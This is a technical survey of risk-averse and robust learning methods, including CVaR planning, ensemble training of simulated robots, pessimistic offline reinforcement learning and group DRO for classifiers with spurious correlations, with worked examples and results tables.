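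Whether that is too conservative depends on the kind of error. Suppose the robot follows plan A for a hundred evenings, which we count as one run. The nominal mean total is 700 points.

| Score at α = 0.5 | Total for 100 evenings | Failure rate with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total | about 629 | 12.4 per cent |
| Nested CVaR | 400 | 20 per cent |

If the true failure rate is 20 per cent every evening, the mean total is 400. The nested score covers this error exactly, but the CVaR of the total falls far short. Accidents largely average out over a hundred evenings, so even the worst half of runs contains only slightly more of them than usual. A budget for the whole run suits errors that occur in a few places. As the run gets longer, it protects less and less against a rate that is wrong at every step, which is how estimated failure rates are usually wrong.

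A shared budget also links the adversary's choices in different states, which makes robust planning intractable in general. Chow and colleagues note an exception that Mannor and others found in 2012, for adversaries that can change only a limited number of parameters along a run. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) studies a more general setting with unbounded costs, in which the planner commits to a policy and nature then responds. It identifies further cases where the robust problem is the same as optimising a coherent risk measure, and shows that neither side needs to randomise, unlike in classical zero-sum games.

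### A test with misplaced obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested whether a CVaR policy still works well when its map is wrong. A simulated vehicle has to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells, containing 80 obstacles, to reach a destination 48 cells from its starting point. With probability 0.05, a move takes the vehicle to a random neighbouring cell. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.95.

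The team computed a risk-neutral policy (α = 1) and a cautious one (α = 0.11) on the original map. They then made 20 altered maps, giving every obstacle a 50 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell in a random direction, to imitate measurement errors in the terrain map. They ran each policy 20 times on each altered map.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
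|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, α = 1 | more than 120 | 18.137 |
| Cautious, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The cautious policy reduced the failure rate from over 30 per cent to just over 1 per cent, and the average cost of its successful runs was only 4 per cent higher. The route itself grew by more than 4 per cent. The costs must already be discounted, since an undiscounted trip across 48 cells would have a cost of at least 48. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference between the two averages corresponds to about ten extra moves on a route of about fifty.

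Discounting also reduces the penalty for late crashes. A run that hits an obstacle after 40 moves has a total cost of about 22.6, not much more than the 18.1 of an average successful run, so minimising expected cost does little to keep the risk-neutral policy away from obstacles near the end. An ordinary planner with a heavier crash penalty might also have kept further away, but the experiment doesn't include one. Chow and colleagues chose a penalty of 40 as a compromise, because higher penalties required more computation.

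The 400 runs are also not independent, because all 20 runs on a map share its obstacles. Six maps with a blocked route could produce 120 failures. The gap between the policies is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. All the reported failures come from altered maps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wrong map from that of ordinary slips.

### What the later correction overturns

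Both policies came from Chow and colleagues' dynamic programme, which Hau and colleagues later showed to be flawed. A dynamic programme works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. This one does so for each combination of state and risk level, and the adversary chooses how to divide the risk among the next states.

The counterexample involves only one decision. A robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, it can take a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or decline and get 0. In the second room, it always gets 10. The risk level is α = 0.5, so the adversary can put any weight on either room.

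If the robot's policy is to decline, the adversary puts all the weight on the first room and the CVaR is 0. If the policy is to gamble, the CVaR is −14. No policy guarantees more than 0, yet the dynamic programme returns 4 because it in effect lets the robot act after seeing the adversary's choice. The adversary's best choice is then a weight of 0.6 on the first room, where both actions give 4, since at any other weight the better action gives more. The resulting error is always optimistic, which is the wrong direction for a method meant to guard against bad outcomes.

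The counterexample contradicts two of Chow and colleagues' theorems, one stating that the computed policy is optimal and the other that the algorithm approaches the optimum as its grid of risk levels becomes finer. Hau and colleagues point out that the error affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They also found that a similar decomposition for entropic value at risk fails even when the policy is fixed. A decomposition for value at risk works because dividing the risk is itself a maximisation, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped without changing the result.

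Proposition 1 still holds because its proof concerns the returns of a given policy and does not use the dynamic programme. The failure counts in the grid world are also still valid, since they come from simulated runs. But it no longer follows that the cautious policy was the best one for α = 0.11.

Another attraction of the approach was that a single computation would give the best policy for every α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that no algorithm can do this in general. In its example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same tracked risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each target level.

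Methods that track the running total of rewards avoid the problem. But under Bäuerle and Ott's update rule, an algorithm that keeps its value estimates within fixed limits, as most do, has only one stable solution, which assigns zero to every state. In the 2026 version by Muni and colleagues, the reward for each step is the amount by which that step reduces the shortfall below a threshold. A robot that is 10 points short and earns 5 gets a reward of 5. The new update rule converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting estimate, and rounding the running total to a grid adds an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. One run covers all risk levels, because each α corresponds to its own starting threshold. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which applies only to policies that track the risk level.

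Learning a CVaR policy also takes more data than learning an ordinary one. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, studied an algorithm that has to learn the transition probabilities while it acts. Its *regret* is the total CVaR it loses over K runs compared with the best policy. For S states and A actions, the main term of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}},$$

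up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The average loss per run is this quantity divided by K, so reaching a given accuracy at α = 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many runs as at α = 1. Earlier work had obtained this rate only for returns with a continuous distribution, which excludes cases as simple as plan A. Chen's proof removes that condition, though it still assumes a finite number of states and known rewards, and smaller terms in the bound grow faster as α falls.

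### Outcomes that the model rules out

Every adversary in these results multiplies the nominal model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. Such an outcome doesn't affect CVaR at any α. The entropic measures have the same limit because they rely on the KL divergence.

A designer can easily produce such zeros by accident. If the robot mops the parquet floor four times without failing, its estimated failure rate is zero, so its CVaR is the same at α = 0.01 as at α = 1. Even over a thousand evenings, a robot with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent has a 14 per cent chance of recording no failures. Regularisation helps by making the estimate nonzero, so that the adversary can multiply it. A prior that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the four moppings raises the estimated failure rate to one in six, and if the true rate is 20 per cent, any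 α of 0.83 or less then covers the difference.

A positive probability may still be too small to help. Suppose the model uses a normal distribution to predict how far the robot will slide on a wet floor. No distance is impossible under this model, but a slide at least ten standard deviations longer than predicted has a probability of less than one in 10²³. If such slides actually happen one time in a hundred, α would have to be around 10⁻²¹ to cover them. The proposition also keeps the rewards fixed, so it gives no protection if the designer has underestimated how bad it is to break a vase.

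The displaced obstacles in the grid world fall outside the theorem for the same reason. On the original map, entering a free cell never causes a crash. When an obstacle moves into that cell, the probability of a crash there goes from zero to one, and no multiplier can turn zero into one.

Wider clearance better explains the cautious policy's success. If all four neighbouring cells are equally likely after a slip, a vehicle next to an obstacle hits it by accident 1.25 per cent of the time. At α = 0.11 the adversary can multiply this by about nine, to 11 per cent, which strongly favours routes that stay away from obstacles. An obstacle that moves by one cell can only block a route that passed within one cell of its old position. So protection against slips, which the theorem covers, happened to help with a map error outside the theorem. An obstacle far from any on the original map would be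 a harder test, because the cautious policy would be no more likely than the risk-neutral one to avoid that spot.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) tried to reach beyond the recorded data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. Their model learns from a policy's real runs and generates complete artificial ones. They steer each step of the generation towards runs with low returns, then train the policy on those runs. The target is CVaR, but the worst α share of runs has no simple boundary that a generator can follow, so they instead weight each run by $e^{-cZ}$, where Z is the run's return and c is a positive constant. The adversary behind the entropic risk uses the same reweighting. Foffano et al. report that their method consistently outperformed existing robust methods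 on simulated robots with altered physics.

Foffano and colleagues write that some of the generated runs come from unexplored regions. This is consistent with the rule about zero probabilities, because the nominal model is the generator, which gives some probability to runs that nobody has recorded. Whether those runs resemble what would happen in an unexplored region depends on how well the generator extrapolates, and lowering α doesn't improve that.

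## Choosing a policy when several models of the environment are plausible

A designer who is unsure how the world works can write down a collection of models, called an *ensemble*, instead of one. The cleaning robot's designer may not know how slippery a wet floor is, but can simulate a hundred floors, from barely slippery to very slippery, and look for a policy that works on most of them. An ensemble can cover some errors that reweighting a single model's outcomes cannot, because an outcome with zero probability under one model may be likely under another.

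### Training on the worst runs

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to simulated robots. Their main test uses the hopper, a one-legged machine that must hop forward as fast as possible without falling. The designer specifies a probability distribution over four physical parameters: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The torso mass, for example, has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with limits at 3 and 9.

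Each round of training draws 240 hoppers from this distribution, and the current policy controls each of them for one run of up to 1,000 steps. The algorithm then updates the policy using only the fraction α of runs with the lowest returns. The policy never receives the mass or the friction as an input, so it has to learn movements that work across the whole range. With α = 1 the procedure maximises the average return over the ensemble, and with a smaller α it approximately maximises CVaR.

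Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable if they used a small α from the start. Their update rule is a *policy gradient*, which makes actions from good runs more likely and actions from bad runs less likely. An untrained hopper falls over almost at once, so the worst tenth of its runs contains little worth repeating. Training on those runs alone mostly discourages actions before the policy has found any that work. The algorithm therefore uses all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst tenth for the next 100. It also needs a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, to determine whether each run is good or bad. Without a baseline, performance dropped quickly after the switch to the worst tenth.

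The stated objective ranks models by their average return, but the algorithm ranks single runs, one per model, so an unlucky run on an easy hopper can end up in the worst tenth. This probably matters little here, because for a given hopper the finished policy's 10th-percentile return was close to its average. In an environment with more randomness, the method would guard against unlucky runs as well as models with low average returns.

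### How much caution helped the hopper

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the trained policies on a grid of physical parameters:

| Share of runs used (α) | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |
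| Single most likely model | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |

The largest improvement in the mean comes from training on many models instead of one. A policy trained only on the most likely hopper averages a return of 1710, and training on the whole ensemble without risk aversion (α = 1) nearly doubles that. Restricting the updates to the worst tenth of runs (α = 0.1) then lowers the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubles the 10th percentile. A return above 2500 roughly corresponds to hopping for the whole run without a fall. With α = 1, more than a quarter of the test cases do not reach that return, compared with between 5 and 10 per cent with α = 0.1.

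Going from the worst tenth of the runs to the worst twentieth lowers the mean by another 6 per cent and also lowers the 10th percentile. Only the 5th percentile rises, by 44 points. The gain may be this limited because each update uses only 12 of the 240 runs, which makes it noisier. Using the worst half of the runs gives lower 5th and 10th percentiles than using all of them. A designer therefore can't assume that slight caution gives any protection, and has to test several values of α.

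### Errors outside the ensemble

In another experiment, every training hopper had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. The result resembles the one with displaced obstacles in Chow and colleagues' grid world, where protection against one error happened to help with another. A hopper trained to cope with different friction and damping may already land in a way that tolerates extra weight. An unmodelled error with different effects, such as a delay in the motors, could be harder to handle.

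If the true hopper differs greatly from the models in the ensemble, the designer can use data from it to adjust the ensemble. After each run on the target robot, the algorithm weights each candidate model by its prior probability times the probability of the observed movements under that model. It then fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates and retrains the policy on that distribution. The test varied mass and friction, and the target lay well outside the likely region of the first distribution. The policy hopped without falling after five runs on the target and performed well after 11. Standard training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 runs on the target.

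The target in this test was a simulated hopper that differed from the others only in the parameters being estimated, so some candidate was always close to the truth. Rajeswaran and colleagues also note that drawing candidates takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and that candidates work badly when they are drawn from a prior that gives the true model a very low probability.

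Foffano and colleagues train on runs from their diffusion model, steered towards low returns, so they don't need a simulator with adjustable physics. Under CVaR, the adversary may multiply a run's probability by at most 1/α. To keep the steering within this limit, they let each of the N denoising steps multiply the probability by at most $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$.

The resulting policies tolerate altered physics, but very large changes still lower their performance in some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suggest this happens because the generated runs remain plausible under the original physics. With the physics unchanged, the steered generator scored 3280 on the hopper, compared with 3347 for the same kind of generator without steering. It scored 4126 compared with 3879 on a running robot, and 4358 compared with 3489 on a walking one. The standard errors reach 626 points, so these scores are stronger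 evidence that caution did no clear harm than that it improved performance.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely from recorded data, such as old robot logs or hospital records. One approach fits a model to the records and then trains the policy inside the model. The optimiser's curse is severe here. The policy shifts towards actions whose results the model overestimates, which tend to be those the records hardly cover, and the system cannot collect new data during training to correct the mistake.

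Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u(s,a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The justification starts from an exact formula for how far the model misjudges a policy's return. Suppose that the model expects mopping to lead to a state worth 10 points nine times in ten, and otherwise to one worth nothing. If the true rate is eight in ten, the model overrates the next state by one point on average. Adding up these discounted differences over all the steps that the policy takes in the model gives the whole gap between the predicted return and the true one.

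The true values of the states are unknown, so the proof replaces them with the largest possible value, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. If $u$ is never smaller than the distance between the modelled and true transition probabilities, and $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then every policy's penalised return is at most its true return. Maximising the penalised return therefore maximises a lower bound on the true return.

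The guarantee also limits how much return is lost through caution. A policy's penalised return is below its true return by at most twice its total penalty, because the penalty is deducted from an estimate that may already be too low by the same amount. The chosen policy's true return is therefore below that of any alternative by at most twice the alternative's total penalty. If the records cover one good policy thoroughly, its penalty is small and the chosen policy must be nearly as good, even if the records contain almost no information about bad policies. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a stronger result for *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. In this setting, a pessimistic method's guarantee is the best that any method can get from the same data, apart from factors that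 depend on the number of features and the length of the run.

In practice the theoretical λ is far too large. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, λ is 99. If the model's probability for one of two possible outcomes is off by half a percentage point, the distance is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.99, almost as much as the largest reward. Designers therefore tune λ. They also have no estimate of u that is certain to exceed the true error, so Yu and colleagues use the variance that their learned models predict. With these changes, the algorithm still has the form used in the theorem, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

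A badly trained model can be worse than no model. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tested an offline method with dynamics models saved early in training. On one dataset, the resulting policy scored lower than the policy from a version of the method that used no dynamics model.

### One risk measure for chance and model error

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) replaces the separate penalty with a risk measure. Its method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks on the recorded data. At each step of a simulated run, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble's pooled predictions, reweights them to make low-value states more likely, and picks one. The reweighting penalises actions whose predicted outcomes vary widely, whether because the environment is random or because the networks' predictions differ.

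In a simple case the penalty has an exact form. Suppose that each network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, that the networks' means are themselves spread with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and that the value of the next state rises or falls by K points per unit. CVaR then lowers the value of the action by

$$k_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $k_\alpha$ depends only on the risk level. It is about 1.75 at α = 0.1 and zero at α = 1. With K = 1, $\sigma_A=3$ and $\sigma_E=4$, the action loses 8.8 points. Chance alone would have cost it 5.3 and disagreement alone 7.0. A single α controls both, so a designer who accepts bad luck but distrusts the model cannot express that preference.

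Rigter and colleagues tested the method on simulated currency exchange with a random rate and on simulated HIV treatment with drugs whose effect varies randomly. They also tested it without the reweighting, and with a single network instead of the ensemble. RAMBO, another offline method, trains its model to produce pessimistic transitions but optimises for the average return. The scores range from roughly 0 to 100.

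| Method | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: mean | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| With a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, aversion to risk doubled the average of the worst tenth of outcomes and lowered the mean by 21 per cent. A single network did almost as well as the ensemble, so nearly all of the protection in that task was against chance rather than model error. In the HIV task, the reweighting raised both the mean and the worst-tenth average, as one would expect if the unprotected policy had been exploiting errors in its model. However, results without the reweighting varied a lot between training runs, and RAMBO, which has no explicit aversion to chance, did about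 as well as 1R2R.

The standard D4RL benchmark has no randomness in its physics, so caution can only help there by guarding against model error. Trained on data from a half-trained policy, 1R2R scored 74.5, 80.2 and 63.9 on three simulated robots. MOPO scored 42.3, 28.0 and 17.8, and RAMBO scored 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. When Rigter and colleagues removed the reweighting from 1R2R, training often failed completely.

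The method did poorly on some noisier tasks. On a walking robot under strong random pushes, with recordings that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 10.8, while a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions reached 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also chose their method's settings by testing policies in the real environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset can't do.

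Like the nested measures of the earlier sections, 1R2R applies its risk measure at every step. It also draws from the whole ensemble at every step. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing one model and keeping it for the whole run. Suppose the cleaning robot's two models give failure rates of 0 and 20 per cent. If it redraws the model each evening, a hundred imagined evenings contain about ten broken vases every time. If it keeps the same model, they contain either none or about twenty, as they would with a persistent error. EPOpt keeps each sampled hopper for a whole run, so its worst runs reflect such errors. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes a related criticism of penalties like MOPO's, which score each prediction separately and do not account for how uncertainty about the dynamics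 affects the long-term return.

### Caution that fades as data arrive

The part of 1R2R's penalty that comes from chance stays in place however much data the system collects. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR only to the uncertainty about the model. They start from a prior over transition probabilities, update it with each observation, and at every step average over the worst α share of the models that remain plausible. Within each model they take the ordinary mean. (Their own notation numbers the risk levels the other way round, so that 0 is the plain average.)

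They prove that for large datasets this caution lowers the estimated value of a step by about

$$\gamma\,k_\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(V(s'))}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of times the system has tried the action in that state, sd(V(s′)) is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and $k_\alpha$ is the same factor as before. If that standard deviation is 10 and γ is close to 1, the deduction at α = 0.1 is about 3.5 points after 25 observations and 0.35 after 2,500. The estimate also contains random error, with a standard deviation of about 2 points after 25 observations. The deduction is therefore 1.75 standard deviations, and for about 4 per cent of datasets the cautious estimate of a single step will still be too high.

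Because the penalty shrinks, a system that keeps learning while it acts can start carefully and end up close to the ordinary best policy. Wang and Zhou prove that its average loss per step, compared with that policy, tends to zero. The proof assumes that the true model belongs to the family being estimated. The robot whose model allows only one slipping probability per room does not meet this assumption, so it would stop being cautious even though its model was still wrong.

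### A test on a physical robot

Most of these results come from simulation. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used a version of MOPO's penalty to train a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Five small networks, which share most of their structure, predict the robot's next state from its recent movements, and u is the disagreement between their predictions.

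Li and colleagues first varied λ and tested the resulting policies outside the learned model. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards inside the model, but the robot collided with things or failed to walk under the true dynamics. At 2.0 or above, the robot often stood still, much as a robot stays on its dock when the adversary's budget is too large. A value of 1.0 worked well.

For the hardware test, the robot recorded about an hour of its own walking, or 180,000 transitions, while following random speed commands inside a safety boundary. The policy trained from recorded data then ran on the robot. A video of the run shows that the approach is feasible, but there is no measured comparison with an unpenalised policy. The recordings contained no falls, so the model was reliable only for ordinary walking. Li and colleagues write that the penalty kept the policy close to ordinary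 walking but was not enough on its own for fully stable learning. The real data lacked labels for when the feet and knees touched the ground, and adding simulated data with those labels made training more stable.

### Whether disagreement reflects the true error

All methods that penalise disagreement assume that an ensemble's members disagree most where they are most wrong. There is good evidence that they disagree more in unfamiliar conditions. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disagreement was on average thirteen times higher for hoppers with friction outside the range of the training data than for those inside it. On a running task with unfamiliar target speeds, it was four times higher.

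Disagreement between models may not reliably rank their errors in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranked a model's prediction errors by size. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, the rank correlation was 0.68 under behaviour like that in the training data and 0.03 under random behaviour. Penalising disagreement can therefore keep a policy near its data, but it may be of little use for choosing the safest of several unfamiliar actions.

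*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the released version of the model that Li and colleagues built for ANYmal. Disagreement between its predictions ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred predicted steps, but was much too small. If the spread of the predictions were a correct standard deviation, the error would stay within it about 68 per cent of the time. It did so 16 per cent of the time at one step and 4.6 per cent over a hundred steps. MOPO's guarantee requires an estimate that is never smaller than the error, and this one is often too small even at the first step.

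A larger λ can make up for a constant shortfall, which is presumably part of what tuning does. But here the factor needed to restore the correct coverage rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 over a hundred steps, partly because the program feeds the average of the five predictions back to every network, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage over a hundred steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The networks also share 89 per cent of their parameters. When Singh trained new ensembles, fully separate networks did better than ones with a shared core, but their spread was still too narrow.

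Singh also found a flaw in the variance that each network predicts. The program draws a random sample from the network's prediction and uses its squared distance from the truth as the loss, so the expected loss is the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance. Predicting less variance always lowers this loss, so the networks learn to predict almost none. The flaw did not affect the ANYmal policy, whose penalty uses only the disagreement between networks, but it would make a penalty based on the predicted variance almost useless. Singh measured one robot with one gait on a small dataset and trained no policies, so the effect of these errors on the robot's walking is unknown.

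Training the networks separately also can't remove errors they all share. If none of the networks has any information about wax on the floor, they will make similar predictions for a freshly waxed corridor, so the penalty there will be small.

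## Why worst-case training of classifiers needs regularisation

EPOpt could always learn from its worst runs, because some simulated hoppers did worse than others throughout training. Large image and text classifiers, however, can often fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no training errors for a worst-case objective to reduce. Regularisation can prevent this perfect fit, so that some training errors remain.

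### High average accuracy with a weak minority

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study classifiers that fail on a minority of cases. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that in the training images 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of landbirds appear over land. A classifier that uses only the background gets about 95 per cent of these images right, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so failing on all of them lowers average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

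The link between bird and background is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with what the label means. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3 per cent, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

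They found the same pattern in two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so a classifier may misjudge a sentence that contains such a word but does follow from the other.

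### Two worst-case objectives

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of the group that currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} L_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g and $L_i$ is the loss on example i. The uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of one group, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The designer has to label the groups in the training data, but the finished classifier doesn't need those labels.

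The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta L}$, where L is that group's current loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With η = 0.1, if one group's loss is 2 points higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by 22 per cent in one step. The network then learns more from that group's examples.

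If the groups are unlabelled, a designer can apply CVaR to the losses on the training examples, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) do in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. At α = 1.2 per cent, CVaR is the average loss over the 56 Waterbirds images with the highest losses, so it is at least as high as the average loss over the 56 waterbirds on land. This upper bound can be loose, because the 56 hardest images may include blurred or mislabelled photographs from every group.

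### The zero-training-loss argument

If ordinary training reduces the loss on every training example to zero, it has also minimised the average loss, the worst group's loss and CVaR at every α. Sagawa and colleagues came close to this in practice. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group's *training* examples was at least 99.9 per cent in all three datasets. The network had learned to classify the 56 waterbirds on land, but probably by memorising details that don't recur in new images.

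*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that giving rare examples extra weight doesn't lead training to a different perfect fit in linear models with more parameters than training examples. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary training.) With squared loss, every gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters, and reweighting the examples changes only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every example, so any reweighting scheme that reaches zero loss ends at the same model, which is the one that implicit regularisation selects in ordinary training. Giving a rare example ten times the weight only makes training fit it sooner.

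In a test with a linear model of 784 weights and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights. If no example's weight shrinks to zero, the proof of this convergence for linear models extends to extremely wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The proof also covers small regularisation penalties. Regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to lower performance on the training data significantly.

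Networks of ordinary width don't follow the theorem exactly. With standard regularisation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent, although the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. It left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 41.1 per cent on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7 to 66.4 per cent on MultiNLI.

### Adding strong regularisation

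Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In one set of runs they raised the weight of the penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In another they stopped training after a single pass through the images, instead of 300 passes for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The text network for MultiNLI, BERT, got 3 passes instead of 20. These are the accuracies on new examples, in per cent:

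| Dataset and regularisation | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
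| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, strong regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't fit everything will misclassify some training examples, and under ordinary training these are the rare ones, because they contribute least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified 35.7 per cent of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO reached 97.5 per cent. The form of regularisation also matters, since heavier penalties on BERT did not improve its worst-group accuracy.

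The results with early stopping exaggerate the advantage of group DRO, because a designer who cared about the worst group wouldn't stop ordinary training after one pass. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method, choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds, 47.8 on CelebA and 66.4 on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7 for group DRO. A simpler method, which samples every group equally often, did almost as well as group DRO on the two image datasets, with 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, but reached only 64.8 on MultiNLI.

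Part of the tuned result comes from an adjustment for group size. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group but by only 1.0 for the largest. The adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is another setting to tune. With $C = 2$, it adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the small groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

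Tuning of this kind needs enough validation examples from each group. The Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. If it had the same proportions as the training data, it would include only about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change the measured accuracy for that group by 7 points. The group labels can be less exact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the worst of the original groups.

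Theoretical work supports the idea that fitting the training data perfectly is itself an obstacle to good worst-case performance. *Malign Overfitting*, by Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), proves that even in very simple settings, classifiers that fit their training data exactly cannot satisfy certain conditions meant to stop them relying on spurious patterns, while a classifier that leaves some training error can. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) constructs a case in which a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model trained with reweighting gets less than a quarter wrong. The case is extreme, since the majority makes up at least 99.95 per cent of the data. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly finds that when a model predicts numbers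 and an adversary shifts its inputs, methods that fit the data too closely can't reach the best possible worst-case error rate.

### Robust objectives that return the ordinary classifier

Regularisation doesn't remove a separate problem, which arises when the adversary can reweight individual examples. Designers usually judge a finished classifier by its *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Every mistake then counts the same, so the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. For CVaR, Zhai and colleagues' 2021 paper gives the result as

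$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\ \text{error rate}/\alpha\}.$$

At α = 0.5, a classifier with a 10 per cent error rate has a CVaR of 0.20, and one with a 12 per cent error rate has a CVaR of 0.24. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore always has the lowest CVaR as well.

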